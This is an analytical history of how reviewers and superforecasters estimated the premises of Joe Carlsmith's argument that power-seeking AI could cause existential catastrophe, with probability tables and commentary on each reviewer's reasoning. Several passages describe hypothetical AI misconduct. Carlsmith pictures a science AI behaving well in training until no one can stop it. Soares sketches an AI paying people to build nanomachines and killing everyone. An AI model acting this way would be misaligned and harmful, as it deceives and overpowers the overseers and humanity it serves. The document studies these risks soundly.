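# How far reviewers and forecasters disagreed on the premises of the AI catastrophe argument

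## What were people asked to estimate?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future potential. By 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had each written a book arguing for concern. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith set out one version of the argument as six premises and gave each a probability. Multiplied together, these give about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Over the next two years, other people estimated probabilities for the same premises or close variants, and their overall estimates differed by factors of up to millions.

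Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and now works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to the research group Forethought's page *Joe Carlsmith*. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. His team's job was to examine the beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes, he recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He shared a draft in April 2021 and posted the report as a preprint in June 2022. In November 2025, the funder announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

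### The six premises

Carlsmith's subject is power-seeking, by which he means AI systems actively gaining or keeping money, computing power, influence or freedom from human control in ways their designers did not intend. He leaves out people who use AI for bad ends, and malfunctions in which a system does harm without seeking power. Unlike a melted-down nuclear plant, a strategic agent might work against the people cleaning up the damage.

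He chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims come true or fail. The main arguments do not depend on the date, and he says a later one would raise his numbers. In plain words, with the short names he later gave them in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), the premises are these:

1. **Timelines.** By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (a term explained below).
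2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment Difficulty.** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **High-Impact Failures.** Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
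5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Carlsmith calls a system advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans agentically if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and the physical environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans but is not strategically aware, because it models only the game.

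An APS system need not match humans at everything, and Carlsmith says he erred towards including weaker systems, some of which might pose little threat even in large numbers. Anyone who reads the first premise as a question about superintelligence is applying a stricter threshold than his, and will probably give a lower probability.

"Incentives" also has an unusually wide meaning. In Carlsmith's example, if people want tables and the only cheap way to make them is out of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants the flammability. Similarly, the second premise can hold because companies want strategic planners, or because the cheapest way to build some other useful system happens to make it a strategic planner.

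The third premise needs the most explanation. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price isn't misaligned, since its objective was fine. It would be misaligned if it competently pursued something its designers did not want. Even a misaligned system may not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a controller for an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. This does harm, but the controller doesn't seize computing resources or resist the engineers who come to fix it.

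He then separates two standards of safety from power-seeking. A *fully* aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, while a *practically* aligned one need only avoid doing so on the inputs it actually receives. The premise concerns only the practical standard, so a system can pass even if its objectives would make it dangerous in circumstances it never meets. Developers can meet this standard by shaping the system's objectives, limiting its capabilities, or controlling where they use it. The premise is also comparative, so it would be false if safe systems were very hard to build but unsafe ones were so obviously unsafe that nobody wanted to deploy them.

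Carlsmith compares the $1 trillion threshold with the costs of past disasters. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars and Chernobyl about $770 billion, while one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. The fourth premise therefore requires damage equal to roughly six Katrinas, summed over all the failures. The fifth differs in kind, because it requires that nearly everyone permanently lose control.

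The last premise depends partly on values. In a talk in March 2022, Carlsmith described an existential risk as one that could destroy the entire future and all the potential of the human species. Disempowerment could in principle happen without destroying that potential. Someone can accept the first five premises and reject the sixth if they expect the AI systems that take over to build a good future, perhaps because those systems are conscious and flourishing, or because intelligent minds tend to converge on good aims.

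### From six probabilities to one

Each probability after the first is conditional: it is the chance that a premise holds *given that all the earlier ones do*. The product rule then gives the chance that everything holds together:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

It may help to picture 1,000 possible futures and to strike out, at each step, the ones where the premise fails.

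| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Futures left out of 1,000 (own arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives | 80% | 520 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 208 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 54 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

Fifty-one in 1,000 is the "about 5%". Each later row's percentage assumes that the earlier premises hold, so on its own it is a poor guide to how likely the event is. For example, the 40% for Disempowerment means that Carlsmith expected humanity to lose control in 54 of the 135 futures where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is not his estimate of the overall chance that humanity loses control by 2070.

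Conditioning each premise on the earlier ones changes the estimates. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, leaving out the one about incentives, and puts Alignment Difficulty at 35% instead of 40%, because without strong incentives an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying. The two figures are consistent if he would put it at about 15% without strong incentives (own arithmetic: 80% of 40% plus 20% of 15% is 35%). When the premises make one another more likely, someone who estimates each in isolation will tend to get too low a product, an error critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

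Carlsmith gave a reason for each number. For Timelines, he relied on his colleagues' forecasts, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070. He put 20% on Incentives being false, mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the valuable work instead. On Alignment Difficulty, he expected full alignment to be very hard but was much less sure that practical alignment would be, since developers would train against any power-seeking they could see, test before release, and face regulation and liability if they got it wrong.

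He thought High-Impact Failures fairly likely if the first three premises hold, because some developers would be careless and competition would push others to follow. He went no higher than 65% because of possible warning shots (smaller failures that come early enough to learn from), limits on what the systems could do, and everyone's wish to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He gave Disempowerment 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far short of disempowering humanity. He gave Catastrophe 95%, but said he hadn't thought about that premise very much.

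The 5% covers only futures where all six premises hold. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking catastrophe could also happen if some of them fail. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

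He was also unsure of the number. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. So even one person, using one set of definitions and one body of evidence, produced a range spanning a factor of 400.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He did not give new estimates for the individual premises, so any premise-by-premise comparison has to use those from 2021. The higher figure also appears in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he quotes the conclusion of an abridgement written for an Oxford University Press volume. In 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology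 AI companies are building destroys humanity's future, this time without a deadline.

### Why the spread comes in factors

Suppose three people estimate the probability of each of an argument's two premises. Anna says 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. Ben says 5% and 4%, which gives 0.2%. Clara says 0.5% and 0.4%, which gives 0.002%.

Measured by ratio, Ben disagrees with Clara exactly as much as he disagrees with Anna. His estimate for each of the two premises is ten times Clara's and a tenth of Anna's. Multiplying the premises makes his total 100 times Clara's and a hundredth of Anna's. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so his total is two orders of magnitude from each of theirs. Measured by subtraction, Ben and Clara are less than a fifth of a percentage point apart, and Anna is far from both.

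Moderate disagreements on each premise can produce a large disagreement about the product, because the ratios between people's answers multiply across the premises. If one person gives all six premises 80% and another gives them all 40%, their products are about 26% and 0.4%, a factor of 64 apart. One very low answer can also create a gap that large, since a product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them.

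Comparing answers by factors can also mislead. Answers of 90% and 99% differ by a factor of only 1.1, although the first person thinks the premise is ten times as likely to be false as the second does. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention also has good reason to care about percentage points. If the expected loss is proportional to the probability, the gap between Anna's and Ben's answers changes that loss by 100 times as much as the gap between Ben's and Clara's.

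### The exercises, 2021 to 2023

Five efforts produced the numbers and arguments compared in the rest of this history:

- **2021–2023:** Open Philanthropy invited philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others to review the report and put probabilities on its premises.
- **2022–2023:** Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put nearly the same survey to 21 superforecasters, people it had selected for exceptional records on short-range questions.
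- **2022:** A community survey collected probabilities on a close variant of the premises from people interested in AI risk.
- **2022–2023:** The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, and then a smaller project in which sceptics and worried experts argued with each other.
- **2023:** Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest offered prizes for essays that might change the funder's mind about AI timelines and AI risk.

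The invited reviewers and the superforecasters answered the questions closest to Carlsmith's own, so their figures compare most directly with his. But even they could mean different things by the same words. Carlsmith warned that he had not made the premises precise enough for a prediction market, and one superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts, one for each of two readings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two sets, as he explains in *Superforecasting the premises*.

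The superforecasters also got a question that the earlier reviewers had not. After multiplying their six answers, they had to say whether, and in which direction, the result differed from the probability they would have given if asked directly about the whole scenario. The first figure is a product estimate and the second is a direct estimate. The two are equal for a person who follows the product rule perfectly.

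## What did the invited reviewers answer, and why?

Carlsmith (2021) published the invited reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, along with his replies, if the reviewer agreed to publication. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, bringing the total to twelve. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

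Four of the twelve are academic philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda work on AI safety, Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Lifland is a forecaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner called himself less steeped in the AI debate when he wrote his review, though he later worked at OpenAI. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

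Reviewers answered on a standard form. In each part of Aschenbrenner's copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), the reviewer reads a summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, says whether it is persuasive, and then gives a rough probability, assuming the earlier premises listed in the question. Open Philanthropy wanted only a loose sense of each person's view. A footnote explains the probabilities in terms of bets. If you think an event is less than 10% likely, you would rather have a $10,000 prize depend on rolling a particular number on a ten-sided die than on the event happening.

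The reviewers could see Carlsmith's numbers, which probably moved some of their answers towards his. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would accept Carlsmith's figures on two premises, and nine answers in the table below match Carlsmith's exactly (own count). Before his review, Garfinkel had also read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
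| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (?) | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (?) | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
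| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | not asked | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |

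Only nine of the twelve reviewers gave all six answers. Soares used the three-premise version from the report's appendix, which also merges the last three premises into one. Wallace gave no figure for Catastrophe, so his 2% is the product of the other five. Carlsmith noted that Anonymous 2 may have meant 0.99% on Timelines instead of 99%, and may have misread the Catastrophe premise. The last column is not always the product of a reviewer's answers. Kokotajlo's six multiply to about 44% (own arithmetic), but he thought multiplying them understated his view.

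Thorstad's 0.00002% is one chance in five million, and Soares's figure is nearly four million times as high. Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the answers range from 0.4% to 77%, a factor of about 190 (own arithmetic). Seven reviewers gave lower estimates than Carlsmith, and five gave higher ones.

### Below 1%

Thorstad put 75% on Timelines, the premise about whether APS systems will arrive, which is ten points more than Carlsmith did. He also agreed that disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe. His very low total comes mostly from his answers of 0.1% on Alignment Difficulty and 0.5% on Disempowerment. Replacing those two answers with Carlsmith's would raise his total to about 0.7% (own arithmetic).

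Thorstad's main doubt concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system behaves in misaligned ways on some inputs, we should strongly suspect that it would also seek power in misaligned ways on some inputs. Thorstad wanted a positive argument for this claim. He also wanted to know what counts as planning and how much of the world a system must understand to be strategically aware. He has since developed the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), which argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong form of the thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

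Carlsmith has conceded part of this. Even if his version of the thesis is true, it would not be a reason to expect power-seeking on the inputs a system will actually receive, which are the ones that matter for Alignment Difficulty. He later wrote that justifying that expectation requires looking at how hard it is to control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances together. He described the part of his report that attempts this as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument.

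That concession is a good reason to be less confident in the third premise, but I don't think it's enough to justify going from 40% to 0.1%.

 Someone who gets there must also start from a very low prior probability, and readers who start elsewhere have little reason to follow.

Garfinkel gave Alignment Difficulty 15% and called it his most important disagreement with the report. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Garfinkel 2021), he accepted that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan would include harmful grabs for power, but he argued that developers don't pick objectives at random. He imagined a planning system whose trainers punish it for anything close to violence and for walking through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment contains only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that door and no others. In a new building it walks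 through fire exits but still refuses to hurt anyone. It is misaligned without seeking power, and Garfinkel couldn't see why such cases should be rare.

Carlsmith found the example useful and granted that a disregard for fire exits gives a system no obvious motive to seek power. He also agreed that training against power-seeking directly might work, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried about how well the lesson would hold as systems became more capable. A system that has learned not to kill people might freeze them instead. Trainers also can't punish everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want the system to do some of those things, such as learning useful information.

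Garfinkel also compared training an AI system to training a toy car that can either start its engine or leave it off. The car can make far more journeys with the engine on, so starting it is better for nearly every objective. But a trainer who wants the engine off can just give negative feedback whenever the car starts it. Adding finer speed settings makes starting the engine even more useful but doesn't make the training any harder.

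Real systems are more complicated, but he doubted that the complications would be enough to turn a helpful personal assistant into a competent world conqueror. He thought training would first have to pass through a long stretch of clumsy attempts at conquest, which people would notice and punish. Carlsmith replied that he was more worried about good behaviour with a bad motive. Suppose early training gives a science AI the goal of learning as much as possible. If it plans and understands its situation, it may conclude that it should behave well until nobody can stop it. Its trainers then reward the good behaviour, and the clumsy attempts never happen. Carlsmith admitted this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never come true.

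This exchange gets closer to a crux than most of the others because it concerns whether dangerous motives would become apparent during training. Garfinkel did not claim to know whether they would. He had some sympathy for the idea that planning substantially increases the risk, but said he was confused about how much it matters.

They also disagreed about human evolution. Garfinkel pointed out that violence often benefited our ancestors, and that by high-end estimates the average ancestor committed perhaps a quarter of a murder. Developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder, so he thought human power-seeking was weak evidence about AI. Carlsmith was using evolution to make the different point that selecting for a result need not produce a creature that aims at it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few men try to donate sperm.

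Garfinkel asked, about the premise as a whole, where safe AI falls between a plane that is very unlikely to crash and a pair of trousers that is very unlikely to explode. Someone could make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce them by accident. Carlsmith liked the comparison. He said that many people in the debate see power-seeking as a very natural failure for AI systems that plan strategically, and that the outlook is much better if they are wrong.

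Garfinkel also gave lower probabilities than Carlsmith on Timelines, High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. For Catastrophe, he imagined an AI that rules like a benign dictator, good in most ways except that it won't give up power. Each of his answers is at least a third of Carlsmith's, but his overall probability is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's (own arithmetic).

Aschenbrenner reached almost the same total while accepting Carlsmith's numbers for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. He gave Timelines 25%, because he expected long-range strategic planning to be much harder to build than human-level language models. He disagreed more deeply about what would happen after a misaligned system started doing damage. He thought other powerful agents would stop it, as they already restrain Amazon and China. In his view, defenders would have specialised AI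 for cybersecurity, and governments could block chip shipments or bomb data centres. He added that society is, if anything, too cautious about new technology, and cited regulators who paused a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems need not protect humans. Humans compete with one another, yet chimpanzees still have very little say over what happens to them. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, that restrain one another but that people can no longer compete with. Aschenbrenner's examples show that rivals can restrain an agent of roughly their own strength, so the examples support his point only if humans, with whatever AI tools they can control, can still compete.

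Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way and deceive people together. Carlsmith thought the failures could easily be correlated without any conspiracy, because if nobody has worked out how to build safe APS systems, everyone who builds them will build unsafe ones. He also noted that training uses most of the computing power, so a finished system might need only a small share of the world's chips to become a serious threat.

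Aschenbrenner gave the Catastrophe premise 50%. He reasoned that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so the systems that did take over would mostly be only slightly misaligned. For example, one might maximise GDP and neglect opera. He also thought a smarter AI might well have better values than ours. Carlsmith rejected both arguments. He expected that in most futures where the first five premises hold, people would have tried to keep control and failed, and he saw no reason why a system trained to maximise clicks should end up with good values.

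Aschenbrenner seems to have counted part of his optimism twice. He said that his 20% for Disempowerment mostly covered catastrophic cases, then halved the result at the next premise, Catastrophe. With Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, his total would be about 1% instead of 0.5% (own arithmetic). But he also hoped that an AI would have better values, which is a separate reason for some discount, so the right correction is probably smaller.

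Anonymous 2, the academic computer scientist, put the probability of Disempowerment far below 1%. This reviewer thought that people's misuse of AI might provide early warnings and lead to corrections that would also help with misaligned systems. They criticised Carlsmith for treating the two dangers separately and had doubts about his definition of APS systems. It is hard to learn much from this reviewer's answers because one is blank and two are ambiguous.

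### From 2% to 12%

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the probability of catastrophe at about 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave the Timelines premise 10%, while Anonymous 1 gave it 90% but put only 10% on High-Impact Failures. Out of 1,000 possible futures, Wallace expects APS systems to be feasible in 100, and misaligned AI to disempower humanity in 17 of those. Anonymous 1 expects APS systems to be feasible in 900, and misaligned AI to disempower humanity in 23 of those (own arithmetic).

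So if APS systems become feasible, Wallace's estimate of the chance of disempowerment is about 17%, while Anonymous 1's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is about 2.5% and Carlsmith's is about 8%. Wallace's overall estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's, but he is more worried than Carlsmith about the systems themselves. If both reviewers learned that APS systems were feasible and changed no other views, Wallace's overall estimate would rise tenfold and Anonymous 1's would barely change.

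Wallace suspected that anyone who knows how to build APS systems will also understand their goals and motivations fairly well. He doubted that developers would teach a system its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, APS systems would arrive later and be easier to align, which fits his 30% on Alignment Difficulty. But he gave High-Impact Failures 95% and Disempowerment 75%, so he thought recovery was unlikely if developers did get alignment wrong.

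Anonymous 1, a software engineer, expected alignment to be hard (80%) but trusted warning shots and feedback loops to prevent very costly failures. They also objected to Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. If these few developers still let a trillion dollars of damage happen, the feedback has presumably failed, which would explain why Anonymous 1 put 90% on Disempowerment.

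Aschenbrenner was similarly confident in correction but counted it under the next premise. He gave High-Impact Failures 65% and Disempowerment 20%, which multiply to 13%. Anonymous 1's 10% and 90% multiply to 9% (own arithmetic), so the two reviewers differed much less on the combined probability than on either premise. Garfinkel had trouble with the boundary between these premises, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy, and these differ a lot in how much they suggest that humanity is about to lose control. He would rather have skipped High-Impact Failures and estimated disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage" at all.

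Tarsney stayed closer to Carlsmith than the other reviewers did. He was somewhat more hopeful about avoiding High-Impact Failures and gave that premise 40%. He gave Catastrophe 80% because, in some futures where AI systems take power, people perhaps ought to have given it to them anyway.

Nanda's 9% combines a lower answer on Incentives (50%) with higher ones on Alignment Difficulty (70%) and Disempowerment (64%). He thought Carlsmith described deployment decisions too much as a rational weighing of costs and benefits, and said too little about bias. He also wanted a separate estimate for warning shots. That would have made it easier to compare Aschenbrenner with Anonymous 1, because reviewers could have said how likely they thought a warning was and how well they expected people to respond.

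Levinstein's overall estimate was 12%. He gave 65% to Alignment Difficulty and 80% to High-Impact Failures, both well above Carlsmith's estimates. He nevertheless raised several possible reasons for optimism. He asked whether aligned AI systems might balance misaligned ones and whether humans have advantages other than intelligence, and he noted that humans, the most intelligent agents we know, are not especially power-seeking. On the pessimistic side, he wanted more attention to the chance that people would hand over power voluntarily, which an account focused on AI systems seizing power could easily miss.

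### 30% and above

Lifland agreed with Carlsmith on Timelines and Catastrophe but gave higher probabilities for the four premises in between. He put Disempowerment at 80%, twice Carlsmith's figure. He explained that the report asks how a particular set of AI systems might cause a catastrophe, but people also need to reach a state in which *no one* deploys such systems, because one developer's success does not make the next developer safe. He compared this to a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, that might be a position in which the major players have slowed down and are using safe systems to police dangerous ones.

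Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state where no one deploys such systems is important, and that he could have said so more prominently. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, including human misuse of well-aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that the report still needed to say which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Lifland's objection seems right at least about Disempowerment, because a reader who pictures one rogue system will probably give it a lower probability than a reader who pictures decades of attempts by many developers.

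Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had a median date of 2030 for Timelines, but his 77% for 2070 was only twelve points above Carlsmith's. He differed from Carlsmith much more on Disempowerment, where he gave 95%. He argued that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that a suitable warning could fail to come in many ways. He was also pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond, and argued that even a little deference to the field's pessimists should affect the estimate. In a comment under the published reviews, he plotted the dates implied by his six answers and said that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic.

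Soares (2021) gave the highest total, 77%, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and said it seemed a bit too low. He reached it by putting 85% on Timelines, 95% on Alignment Difficulty and 95% on the rest. Carlsmith had given Alignment Difficulty 35% in this version, but the two were not answering quite the same question, because Soares replaced the APS definition with his own idea of dangerous AI, a system that can think long and deeply enough to reach what he called "the Scary Stuff".

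His argument starts from decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over everyone else to take control of the world. He thought an AI could get one mainly by thinking well. It could design microscopic machines, pay people over the internet to make the parts, and spread the machines until it could kill everyone at once. He also expected this ability to arrive suddenly, because an AI that had done only 90% of the reasoning for such machines couldn't build ones with 90% of the effect.

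Carlsmith wasn't sure about the sudden jump. The first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before any could cross the Atlantic, so he thought nearly working nanotechnology might also be useful. He was more persuaded when Soares compared 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Carlsmith also said that without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking, he found it harder to explain convincingly how one system takes over. Soares thought these routes were available and easily sufficient.

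Much therefore depends on whether AI systems will become dangerous gradually enough for people to learn from failures. Soares expected that only systems within a narrow range of ability could do enormous damage and still be stopped. Even a clear warning would not reassure him, because he expected a response so incompetent that humanity could fail even if alignment were not especially hard. Carlsmith made the same point about the narrow range when Aschenbrenner suggested that a frightening failure might lead to a global moratorium, but Carlsmith gave it much less weight than Soares did.

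Most of the chance of survival that Soares allowed for came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expected. When Carlsmith asked how Soares's numbers would change if the technology arrived only after 2070, Soares said the odds would be much better.

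## What did the superforecasters answer, alone and as a team?

Unlike most of the invited reviewers, the Good Judgment superforecasters who assessed the six premises had a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract, which also paid for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

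Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report and answered the survey alone in September 2022. The published table lists ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added judgments at this stage. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of updates and took the median (the middle answer) of everyone's latest forecasts.

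| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters as a team, May 2023 (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

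The team gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. By the team's medians, the first three premises all hold in 418 of 1,000 possible futures, compared with 208 by Carlsmith's answers (own arithmetic).

The two counts come close together at High-Impact Failures, where the team's medians leave 104 futures in which misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage and Carlsmith's answers leave 135. Both counts imply a chance of somewhat more than one in ten that this happens by 2070. The counts are much further apart after Disempowerment, which leaves 5 futures on the team's medians and 54 on Carlsmith's answers, and after Catastrophe, which leaves 2 and 51.

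The superforecasters' running product begins to fall well below Carlsmith's at Disempowerment, because their low answer on High-Impact Failures mostly cancels their higher answers on earlier premises. If they had kept their first four medians and accepted his figures for the last two premises, their product would have been about 4%, close to his 5%. Accepting only his 95% for Catastrophe would have raised it from 0.2% to 0.5% (own arithmetic). A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Superforecasting the premises* thought the main disagreements were over both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment.

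This scepticism differs from Garfinkel's and Thorstad's, which centred on Alignment Difficulty, and is closer to Aschenbrenner's view that dangerous systems may well do harm but people will stop them before they take over. We can't tell from the medians whether any one superforecaster held this view, because the median answer on each premise may come from a different person. Multiplying the medians gives 0.2%, while the median of the team's stated overall probabilities was 1%.

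### The individual answers

Individual answers varied widely. The table below lists the forecasters' answers from the first round, when they worked alone, in order of overall probability. The three who gave no single overall figure appear at the end.

| Superforecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
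| Expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 60% | 1% | 0.0% | 5% | 0.0% |
| Expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.000002% |
| Expert 1 | 80% | 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.000009% |
| Expert 6 | 9% | 95% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 95% | 0.04% |
| Expert 10 | 91.5% | 89% | 49% | 0.054% | 29% | 78% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 50% | 15% | 1% | 75% | 0.1% |
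| Expert 5 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 12% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 11 | 35% | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.3% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 90% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Expert 7 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Expert 4 | 67.5% | 72% | 70% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
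| Non-expert 1 | 60% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 98% | 5% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 98% | 7.7% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 12% |
| Expert 9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | none given | 5% | below 0.5% | below 0.5%, or 5% | well below 0.5% |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 95% | below 1% |
| Non-expert 10 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% | 20%, or around 0% |

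Expert 2's total is zero to one decimal place. The lowest figure above zero is Expert 8's, at one in 50 million, and Expert 9's 15% is 7.5 million times as high. Good Judgment had selected these forecasters for the same skill, yet their answers ranged even more widely than the invited reviewers' did.

The totals also fall into two clusters. Fifteen of the 21 forecasters were below 1% and five were at 5% or above. Non-expert 10 gave two answers that would fit either cluster. Nobody gave a total between 0.8% and 5%. The published median of 0.3% is a fair guide to what most of the forecasters thought, but it doesn't reflect the minority who were at least as worried as Carlsmith. The mean of the 18 clear totals is about 2.6%, roughly ten times the median, and the five highest answers account for more than 90% of it (own arithmetic).

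Forecasters in the lower cluster reached their low totals in different ways. Non-expert 2 gave Timelines 5%, and this forecaster's other answers imply about a 2.4% chance of catastrophe if APS systems are feasible, compared with roughly 8% for Carlsmith (own arithmetic). Non-expert 7 gave Timelines 20%, with about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe after that. Much of the low total in both cases came from doubting that the technology would arrive by 2070, as it did for Wallace among the invited reviewers.

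Expert 8 gave both Incentives and Alignment Difficulty 100%, but put High-Impact Failures at 0.001%. Taken literally, these answers mean Expert 8 was certain that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive dangerous ones, and almost certain that the dangerous ones will not do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Someone could believe both if they expected APS systems to become feasible only shortly before 2070, or expected nobody to deploy a system that might be unsafe. But to justify a probability of one in 100,000, they would have to be almost certain of this. Expert 8 declined to make the review public.

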